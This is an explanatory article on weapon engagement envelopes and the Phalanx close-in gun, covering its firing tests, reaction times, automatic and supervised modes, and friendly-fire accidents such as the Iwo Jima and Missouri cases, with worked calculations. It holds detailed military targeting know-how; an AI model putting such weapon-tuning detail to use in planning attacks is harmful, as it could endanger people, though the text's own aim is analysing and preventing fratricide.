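# Engagement envelopes and the automated engagement of friendly aircraft and ships

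## What an engagement envelope is

An engagement envelope is the set of conditions under which a weapon can hit a target, or under which it will fire without a further order. The conditions usually concern range, height, speed, heading and time. Navies, air forces and ground-based air defence units use envelopes partly because missiles and guns have physical limits and partly because a crew may have only seconds to respond to an air attack. Britain's Rapier missile system took six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Computers have done some of this work since the Second World War, when Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the Mark 56, the earliest automatic air defence system.

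Range and speed limits don't distinguish one side's aircraft from the other's, so a friendly craft (an aircraft, ship or drone belonging to the shooter's own side or an ally) can meet every condition in the envelope. Fire that hits a friendly craft, or is aimed at one, is called friendly fire. Military reports also call it fratricide.

### One engagement from start to finish

When a warship's radar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo from an approaching aircraft, the aircraft becomes a contact, which is an object that a sensor has detected. One echo gives little more than a position at one moment. Software or an operator then joins successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of where the object is and how it is moving. The 2017 edition of *JP 3-01*, the US armed forces' joint manual on countering air and missile threats, says that sensors supply detections, which a machine process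 or a person has to evaluate before they become a track. (A newer edition followed in April 2023, according to the US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.) The crew and the computers then work from the track, so an error in it carries over into every later step.

Next, a person or program must label the track as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The evidence may be a sighting, a position report by radio, or a reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio question that a friendly transponder answers. It may also be whether the aircraft keeps to the routes, heights and times that planners give friendly aircraft, which *JP 3-01* calls procedural identification. An aircraft that keeps to them counts as friendly, and one that strays may count as hostile if no other evidence shows that it is friendly.

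If several threats arrive together, the system ranks them. Close-in weapons, the short-range guns and missiles that form a ship's last line of defence, generally engage the most imminent threat first. The next step is the decision to shoot, which US doctrine splits into two authorities. Commit authority lets a unit prepare, for instance by pointing a missile battery at the track or sending a fighter to intercept, and engagement authority lets it fire. Even where one officer holds both, *JP 3-01* treats firing as a separate decision.

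After the shot, the crew or the system assesses the result and fires again if needed. Missile defence planners try to leave time for this assessment, an approach called "shoot-look-shoot", because it saves interceptors. The assessment is also a chance to notice a mistake before firing again.

### Three things that go by the name

"Envelope" and its near-synonym "engagement zone" are used for three different things: what the weapon can reach, the conditions under which it may fire by itself, and the area of air or sea assigned to it.

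A weapon's physical reach varies with the conditions of each launch. Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Weapon Engagement Zone Maximum Launch Range Estimation Using a Deep Neural Network*, describe the reach of an air-to-air missile with three distances. The minimum range is the distance the missile needs to activate its systems and trigger the warhead. The maximum range is the greatest distance at which it will hit a target that does not manoeuvre. The no-escape range lies between them, and within it even a hard evasive turn is very unlikely to save the target. They simulated 50,000 launches of the same missile while varying the height, speed and angles of shooter and target. The maximum range averaged about 12 nautical miles, but the middle half of the launches ranged from under 6 to nearly 17, and the longest reached almost 41.

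Much of that variation comes from the target. *Inferring Turn-Rate-Limited Engagement Zones with Sacrificial Agents for Safe Trajectory Planning* (2026) separates a weapon's reachable region, which depends on the weapon alone, from its engagement zone, which depends also on where the target is and which way it is heading. A weapon with range $R$ and speed $v_P$ can fly for at most $R/v_P$ seconds. In that time a target at position $x$, holding heading $\psi$ at speed $v_E$, moves on by $v_E R/v_P$. The target is inside the engagement zone if the place it will have got to is inside the reachable region:

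$$x + v_E\,\frac{R}{v_P}\,(\cos\psi,\ \sin\psi)\ \in\ \text{reachable region}$$

In a simplified example that ignores the distance lost in turning, a missile flies 10 km at 1,000 metres per second. This takes ten seconds, during which an aircraft at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 km. An aircraft 11 km away and flying outward is out of reach, because it will be 13.5 km away when the missile reaches its maximum range. If the same aircraft were flying inward, it would be 8.5 km away by then and within reach. A friendly pilot can therefore enter an envelope by changing course, with hardly any change of position, so aircraft computers usually redo the calculation in flight from the orientation of both shooter and target, as *PoKER* (2026), a study of missile kill probabilities, explains.

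Engagement criteria are the programmed tests a contact must pass before the weapon treats it as a target. Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided 20 mm ship's gun that can search, track and fire without an operator's order. Its criteria are mainly about a contact's speed and whether its path leads to the ship. People choose the criteria and can change them. The criteria may exclude many contacts that the gun could easily hit.

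The assigned zone is drawn on a chart. *JP 3-01* defines a weapon engagement zone as airspace in which responsibility for engaging threats "normally rests with a particular weapon system". A missile engagement zone is assigned to surface-to-air missiles and a fighter engagement zone to fighters; where the two overlap on the map, planners may separate them by height. A fleet's missile zone moves with the aircraft carrier or other ship it protects. Commanders can also open a joint zone, where missiles and fighters engage targets at the same time, but the manual reserves this for situations in which they have great confidence in their picture of the airspace and can keep the missiles off their own fighters. The word "normally" matters because a zone divides responsibility but does not itself prevent weapons from firing, and a ship under attack keeps its right of self-defence in any zone.

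The term "weapon engagement zone" is ambiguous. Dantas and colleagues point out that the US military defines it by responsibility for airspace, while they use it to mean a weapon's reach. *JP 3-01* switches to "engagement envelopes" when it advises planners to place weapons so that their reach overlaps. A report that an aircraft "entered the engagement zone" may therefore mean that a missile could hit it, or only that a missile crew was responsible for that airspace.

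A hypothetical case shows how the three differ. A frigate has an automatic gun with a range of 2 km, and its crew has set the gun to fire on anything approaching the ship faster than 150 metres per second. The air around the ship, up to 3,000 metres, is a missile zone assigned to the frigate.

- A friendly helicopter hovers 1 km astern. It is within the gun's reach and inside the assigned zone, but it fails the criteria because it is not closing.
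- A friendly jet is 20 km out and coming home low at 250 metres per second. It passes the tests of speed and heading and is inside the assigned zone, but the gun cannot reach it. Seventy-two seconds later it is 2 km away and everything is satisfied, though the pilot has done nothing except fly home.
- Another friendly jet patrols at 6,000 metres, in a fighter zone. The frigate's long-range missiles can reach it, but the frigate does not have charge of that airspace.

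### Four questions before firing

To avoid firing on its own side, a force has to answer four separate questions about an aircraft or ship: whether the weapon can hit it, whether it behaves like a threat, whether it is friendly, and whether firing is permitted. A wrong answer to each question leads to a different kind of accident.

Whether the weapon can hit something depends on its reach, and anyone assessing this has to consider the target and everything near it or along the path of the rounds. A crew that wrongly believes a friendly aircraft is clear can shoot that aircraft down while aiming at something else. This kind of accident happened in 1996, when a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6E after a human order to fire.

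Behaviour refers to how a target moves. An attacking missile flies fast and straight at the ship, and a friendly aircraft hurrying to land occasionally does the same. In this kind of accident, the ship shoots down a friendly aircraft because of how it was flying, even though every instrument measured its flight correctly.

A target's behaviour does not establish its identity, since an enemy may be retreating and a friend may be on a collision course. The US Air Force's *Counterair Operations* treats identity separately, with three levels of combat identification: whether the track is friend, foe or neutral; what type of craft it is; and what it intends. The typical accident starts when a friendly craft does not answer IFF. IFF can confirm a friend but not an enemy, so a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder looks much like a hostile one. SIPRI notes that IFF is uncommon on close-in weapons.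 Without it, the gun's circuits can still assess reach and behaviour, but any check that the target is not friendly has to come from the crew, and there may be none.

Permission to fire comes from the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, and against what, a force may fire. A crew can read its orders too broadly, or leave a weapon free to fire automatically when friendly forces are nearby. An accident that results is a failure of authority, even if the track was perfect. Permission can also depend on the answers to the other questions. In an example in *JP 3-01*, the smallest short-range units may engage cruise missiles and drones on their own authority, while the decision to engage enemy aircraft normally stays with a commander at sector level or above. A unit that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a cruise missile may therefore fire without consulting the senior officer who might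 have caught the error.

All four can also err in the other direction, in which case the ship or base is hit. According to *JP 3-01*, commanders facing many simultaneous attackers may have to accept weaker identification and a greater risk of friendly fire so that no missile gets through.

### Who starts the firing

Accounts of accidents often fail to distinguish between three arrangements. In the first, a person orders the system to fire. In the second, the system recommends a target and waits for a person to approve. In the third, called automatic mode, the system begins firing when its criteria are met, unless a person stops it. Specialists describe a system that waits for approval as having a human "in the loop", and one that fires under supervision as having a human "on the loop".

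You cannot tell from the weapon's name which arrangement was in force. The US Patriot and Israeli Iron Dome missile systems can operate either with human approval of each launch or under human supervision, depending on the threat. On ships with Aegis, the US Navy's integrated combat system, crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. USS *Vincennes* carried Aegis when it destroyed an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, on 3 July 1988. According to SIPRI, the system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew mistook the airliner for a combat aircraft diving to attack, and the officers decided to fire. The error was therefore human, though people cite the case as a failure of automation.

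A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. The Pentagon's 2023 definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts such weapons as autonomous even though the operator can override them. The directive behind that definition, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has a standing category for their use in local defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. The terms remain in dispute, as Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. *JP 3-01* uses "autonomous" in another sense, for a missile unit that has lost contact with headquarters and whose human commander then takes full responsibility for firing.

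Militaries use supervised modes where a person could not approve each shot in time, according to *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security. Because time is so short, the operator may also be unable to prevent a wrong engagement, and can only stop the weapon from going on to another.

Supervised fire may spread beyond close defence. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says that a revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates action to ones in which AI initiates it and humans monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

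### How many countries have them

SIPRI found automatic air defence systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries in 2017, and 63 of them had more than one type. Scharre and Horowitz had counted at least 30 countries two years earlier. The two counts cover different things, so they do not show that the number of countries with these weapons tripled in two years. SIPRI included any country that owned such a system, even a missile system as old as the Soviet S-75 of 1957. Scharre and Horowitz looked for defences with a human-supervised autonomous mode, and included some still in development. Nobody seems to have published a newer count of either kind. It is harder to establish how many countries actually let these weapons fire under human supervision alone, because governments disclose little about the modes their crews use. SIPRI assumes that close-in weapons normally run that way because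 they have so little time to react.

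## Setting the conditions under which an automated gun fires

Phalanx is the most numerous close-in weapon in the world, according to *Description for Phalanx*, a page on the naval reference site NavWeaps. In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with small, low-flying missiles, which warships then had little means of stopping. General Dynamics designed Phalanx, an automatic gun, to meet this threat, and the US Navy first took it to sea in 1980 on the aircraft carrier USS *Coral Sea*. Two radars, a computer and a six-barrelled gun share one mount. The ship supplies little more than electric power, cooling water and its own heading. A navy can therefore bolt a Phalanx onto almost any vessel, but the computer gets its information about a contact mainly from the mount's own radars.

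### From first echo to ceasefire

*Close-In Weapon System Radar*, part of the U.S. Navy training manual *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), describes an automatic and a manual mode for Phalanx. In manual mode, the program displays "recommend fire" and the operator fires the gun. An override lets the operator break off from a target.

An engagement begins with the search radar, which turns 90 times a minute and so passes each bearing every two-thirds of a second. A missile flying at 300 metres per second moves 200 metres between passes. To pick it out from waves, rain and land, the radar compares the phase of successive echoes, which stays nearly constant for a stationary object and shifts for a moving one through the Doppler effect. Rzemien and Roulette, in *Coherent Data Collection Efforts in Support of Phalanx*, a 1997 article on tests of the radar, write that the designer must keep the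 radar sensitive enough to detect small, fast targets without producing too many false alarms. The sea alone caused more false alarms than the engineers had expected. Breaking waves can return strong echoes for several seconds. On one ship, two Phalanx mounts also interfered with each other and produced false detections.

Once the program has a track, it tests whether the contact is a threat, and it ranks up to six threats at a time. When the chosen target is about 8 km away, the mount turns to face it and the tracking radar takes over, which covers a much smaller area but measures more precisely. If the gun is in automatic mode, it opens fire when the target is about 2 km away.

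Published distances vary. NavWeaps gives 5 miles for the tracking radar's lock and about 2 miles for opening fire, but its page on the gun's versions gives 4,000 yards (3.6 km) as the distance at which one version engages. Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, gives 4,600 yards (4.2 km) for the lock and 2,000 yards (1.8 km) for opening fire. The versions differ, and the targets presumably do too. This section uses the round figures of 8 km and 2 km to calculate times.

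While the gun fires, the tracking radar follows both the target and the outgoing rounds. The computer calculates how close the rounds will pass to the target and shifts the aim to bring that distance to zero. This is called closed-loop spotting, and Naval Gazing reports an estimate that it makes the gun about ten times as lethal. NavWeaps reports that the third round fired is usually on target. If so, the first aim must be very good, because at 75 rounds a second the third round leaves less than 0.03 seconds after the first, too soon for any correction.

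Phalanx keeps firing until the target disappears from the radar, or until the target's speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. The program then moves to the next threat or ceases fire. NavWeaps and Naval Gazing both state that Phalanx never reads an IFF reply. The Navy manual is consistent with this, since it lists IFF as a separate input to the Ship Self-Defense System, a network that combines a ship's sensors and weapons and can control Phalanx. A ship may therefore display an aircraft's IFF reply while the gun, working alone, treats the same aircraft as a target.

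### The three tests

The Navy manual does not list the tests that a contact must pass. NavWeaps gives three:

- The contact's range from the ship must be decreasing. The program discards anything outbound.
- The contact must be able to manoeuvre to hit the ship, judging by its heading and speed.
- Its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum. The operator can adjust both limits by hand.

The first test needs only the contact's position $p$, measured from the ship, and its velocity $v$ relative to the ship. The range is falling when $p \cdot v$ is negative. For the second test, an obvious starting point is to ask how near the contact will come if it holds its course and speed. It makes its closest approach after a time $t^*$, at a distance $d$:

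$$t^* = -\frac{p \cdot v}{|v|^2}, \qquad d = |p + v\,t^*|$$

Suppose a contact is 6 km away, closing at 170 metres per second and drifting sideways at 17. Then $p = (6000,\ 0)$ and $v = (-170,\ 17)$. The time to closest approach is $1{,}020{,}000 / 29{,}189$, or about 35 seconds. By then the contact has drifted almost 600 metres to the side, and it passes the ship at about that distance.

A program that ignored every contact predicted to miss by more than 500 metres would ignore this one. Such a rule has two flaws. The predicted miss is sensitive to small errors. If the radar's measurement of sideways speed is off by 5 metres per second, the prediction at 6 km moves by about 175 metres. The more serious flaw is that a missile can turn, so the second test covers what the contact could do as well as where it is going.

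Groves, Blair and Gray (1994), in *Some Concepts for Target Trajectory Predictions*, worked out the geometry of such a test at a US Navy laboratory. Their report proposes methods for weapons such as Phalanx and does not describe the program inside the gun. They assume that a contact cannot hit anything behind it, and that it has some greatest sideways acceleration, which limits how tightly it can turn. A contact with speed $|v|$, at range $R$, whose heading is at an angle $\theta$ to the direction of the ship, can curve round to the ship along a circle of radius $R/(2\sin\theta)$. To fly that circle it needs a sideways acceleration of

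$$a = \frac{2\,|v|^2 \sin\theta}{R}$$

If $a$ is more than the contact can manage, the ship is safe for the moment. (Groves and colleagues also allow for a straight final run at the ship, which makes the required turn tighter.)

The contact that was going to miss by 600 metres would need an acceleration of about 1 metre per second squared to reach the ship, a tenth of the acceleration of gravity ($g$). An airliner turns harder than that in ordinary flight. A jet 6 km away, flying at 250 metres per second and heading 60 degrees off the direction to the ship, could reach it with a turn of under 2 $g$. Groves and colleagues ran examples with limits of 8 and 15 $g$. With limits that high, the second test excludes very few contacts that are several kilometres away and flying in the ship's general direction.

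They also explain why a defender should assume that the contact is aimed at the ship. If it is not, they write, "the ship is safe although some defensive rounds may be wasted". This is true for the ship, but it ignores the possibility that the contact has a friendly crew. They limit the assumption to a ship defending itself, because in a group of ships the contact may be heading for a different one, as a friendly jet would be if it were approaching an aircraft carrier next to the gun's own ship.

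A returning jet can pass the turning test as well as the tests of range and speed. Suppose, for illustration, that the crew has set the speed limits at 150 and 1,000 metres per second and that the program allows for turns of up to 8 $g$. The jet is 6 km from an escort ship, flying at 250 metres per second on a path that will take it 300 metres to one side of the escort and on to the carrier. Its range is falling, its speed is well within the limits, and it could hit the escort with a turn of about 0.1 $g$. Sixteen seconds later it is 2 km away, and a Phalanx in automatic mode opens fire unless someone stops it.

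Jalopnik's *Watch As This Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* describes a video in which a US Harrier jet makes a high-speed mock attack run on the landing ship USS *Germantown*. The ship's unloaded Phalanx follows the jet and goes through the motions of firing for about seven seconds. Because the attack was staged, the video doesn't show how often ordinary flying would set off the gun, but it does show a friendly aircraft meeting every automatic condition for firing. A better-known video, in which a Phalanx points at a passing Boeing 737 and then lowers its barrel, is weaker evidence. The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* points out that the gun has modes in which it cannot fire without approval.

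### How many seconds there are

The case for letting the gun fire by itself is that there is little time to respond. A missile at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, takes 20 seconds to fly from 8 km to 2 km from the ship, and hits it less than 7 seconds later. At 900 metres per second, those times are about 7 seconds and 2 seconds. The Navy manual covers threats in the same speed range, from Mach 0.9 to above Mach 2, and puts the time between first detecting a missile and engaging it at less than a minute.

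The gun uses up some of this time. Naval Gazing gives about 3 seconds for the system to react to a new target, and a mount that turns at 115 degrees per second needs more than a second and a half to swing halfway round. The rounds leave the barrel at about 1,100 metres per second, so if the gun fires at a 300-metre-per-second missile 2 km away, the first rounds would meet it roughly 1.6 km from the ship if they lost no speed on the way, and closer in practice. That is near the gun's maximum effective range, which NavWeaps gives as 1,490 metres, so there would be little point in opening fire much earlier. Destroying a missile very close to the ship is also of little use, because wreckage and burning fuel keep travelling forward. According to Naval Gazing, the original specification required the gun to stop missiles at least 230 yards (210 metres) away. The slower missile reaches that distance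 6 seconds after passing 2 km, and the faster one after 2 seconds.

If the recommendation to fire appears when the missile is 2 km away, and an operator takes 5 seconds to read it, check another display and press the button, the slower missile will be 500 metres from the ship by the time the operator presses the button, and the faster one will have hit it almost 3 seconds earlier. Kunstmann (2025) puts the official case in similar terms in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy laboratory that tests these guns, writing that the designers wanted the guns to respond faster than humans can react.

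The argument is weaker for a single subsonic missile that the crew has watched since it was at least 8 km away, because the operator has 20 seconds to prepare and may need only a moment to approve firing. The argument is much stronger when missiles are supersonic, several come at once, or the first one appears late.

At about 11.30 at night on 30 January 2024, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile. The destroyer USS *Gravely* shot it down in the Red Sea, and CENTCOM reported no damage or injuries. Four officials told CNN that the missile came within a mile of the ship (Bertrand, 2024, *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*). American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the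 speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 km/h, or just over 300 metres per second. At that speed a missile takes more than 40 seconds to cover eight miles, and 5 or 6 seconds to cover the last mile.

A senior defence official confirmed that *Gravely* had used Phalanx but declined to say why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile first, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested to the paper that the missile may have flown low over the sea, so the crew might not have seen it until it was well inside the range of those weapons. The incident shows how little time there can be to respond, but none of these accounts gives the gun's mode, so it is unclear whether the gun began firing by itself or an operator fired it. RTX, whose Raytheon business now makes Phalanx,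 calls this the weapon's first engagement at sea. It came 44 years after the Navy first installed Phalanx, so there is little evidence of how well the gun's settings work against real missiles.

### Wider and narrower limits

A crew could protect friendly aircraft most easily by raising the minimum speed. Lowering the maximum would help little, because it would exclude supersonic missiles first. But a higher minimum could also keep the gun from firing at missiles and attack drones that fly no faster than friendly aircraft. The table applies three minimums to seven imaginary contacts. All seven contacts are closing and able to hit the ship, so speed alone determines whether the gun fires in automatic mode. The speeds and settings are illustrative.

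| Contact | Speed (m/s) | Minimum 40 m/s | Minimum 150 m/s | Minimum 280 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy attack drone | 50 | Fires | Holds | Holds |
| Friendly helicopter | 70 | Fires | Holds | Holds |
| Friendly jet, returning | 250 | Fires | Fires | Holds |
| Enemy missile, slow | 270 | Fires | Fires | Holds |
| Enemy missile, typical | 300 | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Friendly jet, in a hurry | 310 | Fires | Fires | Fires |
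| Enemy missile, supersonic | 900 | Fires | Fires | Fires |

With the lowest minimum speed, the gun fires on all four enemy contacts and all three friendly ones. With the highest, it holds fire on two of the friendly contacts, but also on the drone and the slow missile. No minimum separates all the enemy contacts from the friendly ones, because the friendly fast jet is faster than two of the missiles. The test of turning ability has the same problem. If the program assumes that contacts can turn only gently, it dismisses more passing friendly contacts, but also any missile that turns sharply at the last moment, which Groves and colleagues warned future missiles would be able to do.

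How wide the limits should be depends on how likely it is that a contact is a missile. Call that probability $q$. Suppose that holding fire against a missile would cost $D_s$ lives on the ship, and that firing on a friendly aircraft would cost $D_f$ lives in the air. Counting only lives, and assuming that the gun always hits, firing is the better choice when

$$q\,D_s > (1-q)\,D_f, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{D_f}{D_s + D_f}$$

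Two missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987 while its Phalanx was on standby. If a missile strike would kill 37 people and shooting down a friendly jet would kill its crew of 2, firing reduces expected deaths when the probability that a contact is a missile exceeds about 5 per cent. For a ship under regular missile attack, the probability may well be higher than that for any unidentified contact coming in fast and low. During a peacetime exercise, when every aircraft for a hundred kilometres may be friendly, it is close to zero, and the same firing limits would be reckless. The calculation leaves out a good deal, such as the loss of the ship and the harm stray rounds can do, but it shows why no single setting can be right for both situations and why it matters that an operator can change the limits.

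Well-set limits can also fail if the radar measures a contact wrongly. A hovering helicopter has no speed towards the ship, so it should fail both the first test and the third. But its rotor blades move fast and shift the radar echo much as an approaching missile would. According to Naval Gazing, the original Phalanx radar was liable to mistake the blades' motion for that of the whole aircraft, and so to show a helicopter approaching much faster than it was. A higher minimum speed would not reliably have protected the crew, because the program was comparing the limit with a false speed. The radar on the next version corrected this.

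### Later versions and the camera

Each new version of Phalanx has been able to engage more kinds of targets. The first, Block 0, dealt mainly with low-flying targets. Block 1, which the US Navy introduced in 1988, could engage faster targets and find diving missiles by searching from the horizon up to steep angles. Block 1A followed in the 1990s with a better computer for tracking targets that manoeuvre. Naval Gazing reports one estimate that this computer doubled the gun's maximum range. Block 1A could also exchange information with the rest of the ship's combat system.

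Block 1B went to sea in 1999 with a thermal camera on the side of the mount. The camera was mainly meant to deal with contacts that the automatic tests exclude, such as small attack boats and hovering helicopters, which may be dangerous but move too slowly to count as missiles. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), an official fact sheet, lists small fast boats, helicopters and drones among the threats the camera lets Phalanx counter. According to General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024), the camera has an automatic tracker, so the gun can stay on a target once the operator has found it. Against boats, the gun fires bursts of 50 rounds, with a pause after each to check whether the target is still there.

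Rzemien and Roulette, writing while the Navy was still testing the camera, describe the operator as starting the firing at such targets; the gun does not choose them by itself. In their own trials, the radar adequately detected both a 12-metre attack boat and a small inflatable. But they had not fully dealt with false alarms, and they said engineers would have to do so before making the tracking of surface targets automatic.

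According to RTX, the control stations of Block 1B let operators track and identify a target by sight before engaging it. This is the more important change for friendly aircraft, because earlier versions gave operators only radar data, in which a jet and a missile at the same speed and heading may look much alike.

The camera's picture helps only if someone looks at it in time, and neither RTX's nor the Navy's descriptions suggest that the program uses it to tell friend from foe. According to Naval Gazing, the search radar keeps looking for missiles while the operator is using the camera against a boat, and the gun can still engage a missile automatically. A friendly jet returning while the operator is watching the boat could meet all the criteria for automatic engagement.

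## Checking what else lies in the line of fire

Phalanx's three tests are based only on the contact's movement, not on what is beside or behind the contact. The gun can therefore fire at a real threat and still hit a friendly ship, because rounds that miss keep going.

The gun's effective range is only about 1.5 km, but its rounds can travel about 5.5 km. Since area grows with the square of distance, the rounds can fall on more than 13 times as much sea as the gun can usefully cover. Three accidents between 1983 and 1991 show what can go wrong in that space, and preventing each one would have required a different extra condition.

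### USS Antrim, 1983

On 10 February 1983 the American frigate USS *Antrim* was testing weapons and training out of Norfolk, Virginia, when a target drone "skipped off the surface" and struck it, according to a ship history on HistoryCentral. Fire broke out in the wardroom and electronics compartments. According to a chronology of naval accidents on the Comms Museum website, the ship was firing its Phalanx at the time, and a civilian instructor died of burns when the drone's leftover fuel caught fire. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *USS Antrim (FFG-20)* reports that he had been asleep in his bunk.

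Popular accounts say the gun had already hit the drone at close range, and the wreckage bounced off the water into the ship. The three histories are consistent with this, but none mentions a hit or gives the gun's mode.

If the popular account is right, the gun destroyed its target too late, because nothing required it to do so at a safe distance from the ship. Suppose a drone is flying at 200 metres per second, 15 metres above the sea, when the rounds wreck its engine and controls. Ignoring air resistance, an object at height $h$ takes $\sqrt{2h/g}$ seconds to fall. Here that is 1.75 seconds, during which the wreck travels another 350 metres. If the drone were hit 210 metres away, the minimum distance in the original Phalanx specification, the wreck would reach the ship before it fell into the water. A wreck that skips off the water can hit the ship from farther away.

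In an exercise, the simplest precaution is to fly the drone past the ship rather than straight at it. A drone on course to pass 300 metres to one side could still turn and hit the ship, so the gun would still treat it as a threat. This makes the exercise less realistic, because the crew never sees how the gun performs against a head-on attack. A drone can badly damage a ship whether or not a gun has hit it. In 2013 one struck the cruiser USS *Chancellorsville* and did more than $30 million of damage to its computer room, the most serious such accident since *Antrim*, according to Navy Times' *Cruiser sailors awarded for heroism after drone strike* (2015).

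### USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima, 1989

Six years later, on the afternoon of 11 October 1989, the amphibious cargo ship USS *El Paso* was in a gunnery exercise with the amphibious assault ship USS *Iwo Jima*, about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk. Objects from *El Paso*'s Phalanx killed *Iwo Jima*'s navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injured another sailor. *From a contemporary news report* (1989), a press story reprinted on a website about Arlington National Cemetery, gives these details. Some later accounts date the accident to 13 October, the day the story appeared.

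The Navy had not explained the cause by then, and the story doesn't give the gun's mode. The usual explanation is that the gun hit a target drone, fired at it again as it fell, and sent rounds into *Iwo Jima*'s bridge. This is plausible because the program waits for the target to vanish from the radar or change its motion abruptly, and a drone falling in one piece and still moving towards the ship may do neither for a second or two.

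As a target descends, the line of fire also drops towards other ships. For example, if a gun mounted 15 metres above the water fires at a drone 1 km away at a height of 100 metres, rounds that miss will be more than 170 metres up when they pass over a ship 2 km away on the same bearing. If the drone drops to 20 metres without changing bearing and the gun follows it down, the rounds will reach the ship at a height of about 17 metres, or somewhat less with air resistance, which is low enough to hit the upper parts of a large ship.

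The missing condition here was a better test of when a target counts as dead, but it would be hard to write one that suited both accidents. Stopping at the first sign of a hit would have made *Iwo Jima* safer. *Antrim* would have had reason to keep firing, because more hits might have broken up the wreckage still heading for the ship.

One possible rule is to stop firing once the program predicts that the wreck will land well short of the ship. A wreck at height $h$, moving towards the ship at speed $v$, will travel about $v\sqrt{2h/g}$ before it reaches the water. The program must first establish that the object is falling and not diving on purpose, as a missile may do. An object in free fall drops only 1.2 metres in the first half second and 4.9 metres in the first second. The Los Angeles Times' *SHIELDING U.S. WARSHIPS*, a newspaper guide from 1991, gives a firing rate of 3,000 rounds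 a minute, so waiting one second to be sure means firing 50 more rounds.

### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

The third accident happened in combat. At 4.52 in the morning on 25 February 1991, an Iraqi battery in Kuwait fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of American and British ships, according to *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, the US Naval History and Heritage Command's history of the frigate USS *Jarrett*. One missile soon fell into the sea. The other flew towards the battleship USS *Missouri* at 605 knots (311 metres per second), about 114 metres above the water. The *Jarrett* and a helicopter released decoys, including chaff, a cloud of thin metal strips that confuses radar. The British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot the missile down with two Sea Dart missiles.

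That history does not mention that *Jarrett* hit *Missouri*. The hit appears in GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a Pentagon investigation into troops' exposure to depleted uranium. *Missouri* had also fired chaff, and *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a quick burst at the chaff. *Missouri*'s former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. All but one left dents and bounced off. The other went through thin metal and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

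So the crew had chosen the automatic mode, and the gun then targeted the chaff. GulfLINK mentions no human order to fire and attributes the burst to an unexplained malfunction. A chaff cloud soon drifts at about the speed of the wind. If the wind was 10 metres per second, the cloud should have been too slow to meet any sensible minimum speed. The crew may have set the limit very low, or the radar may have measured a false speed, as early Phalanx radars could do with a helicopter's rotor blades. *Missouri*'s four Phalanxes were also in automatic mode but did not fire, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. This is weak evidence that *Jarrett*'s gun was faulty, because the same cloud would have looked different from *Missouri*. Chaff moving away from *Missouri* would have failed the range test there, but might have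 been approaching *Jarrett*.

The condition for what counts as a target either failed or was missing. A designer can try to make the program reject chaff, but chaff is designed to give a radar a convincing echo, and a filter that is too strict might also reject a missile flying through the cloud.

According to GulfLINK, *Jarrett* was "two to three miles" from *Missouri*, which is 3.7 to 5.6 km in nautical miles or 3.2 to 4.8 km in land miles. Either way, the distance was at least twice the gun's effective range, so *Jarrett*'s gun would not have been much use in defending *Missouri*. An officer who judged the danger to other ships by the effective range would have thought *Missouri* safe, but nearly all of that span is within the 5.5 km that a round can travel. The distance explains why there was so little damage, since the rounds had lost most of their energy by the time they arrived.

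### Barring bearings

A barred sector is a range of directions in which the gun may not fire, whatever the contact there is doing. It could have protected both *Iwo Jima* and *Missouri*. It works even if no one understands why the gun is aiming at the wrong target. If the bar acts directly on the firing circuit, it stops a burst in that sector whether the gun is aiming at chaff, a falling drone or nothing.

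The condition is easy to write down. Suppose a friendly ship of length $\ell$ is at distance $L$ and bearing $\beta_f$, and the gun points along bearing $\beta$. If a round can travel a distance $R_{max}$, the gun should hold fire when

$$L < R_{max} \quad \text{and} \quad |\beta - \beta_f| < \arctan\!\left(\frac{\ell}{2L}\right) + m$$

where $m$ is a safety margin for spread, errors in position and rounds aimed slightly to one side. *Missouri* was about 270 metres long. Seen from the side at 4.5 km, it takes up 3.4 degrees of the horizon. With a margin of 5 degrees on each side, the barred sector is a little over 13 degrees wide, or about 4 per cent of the full circle.

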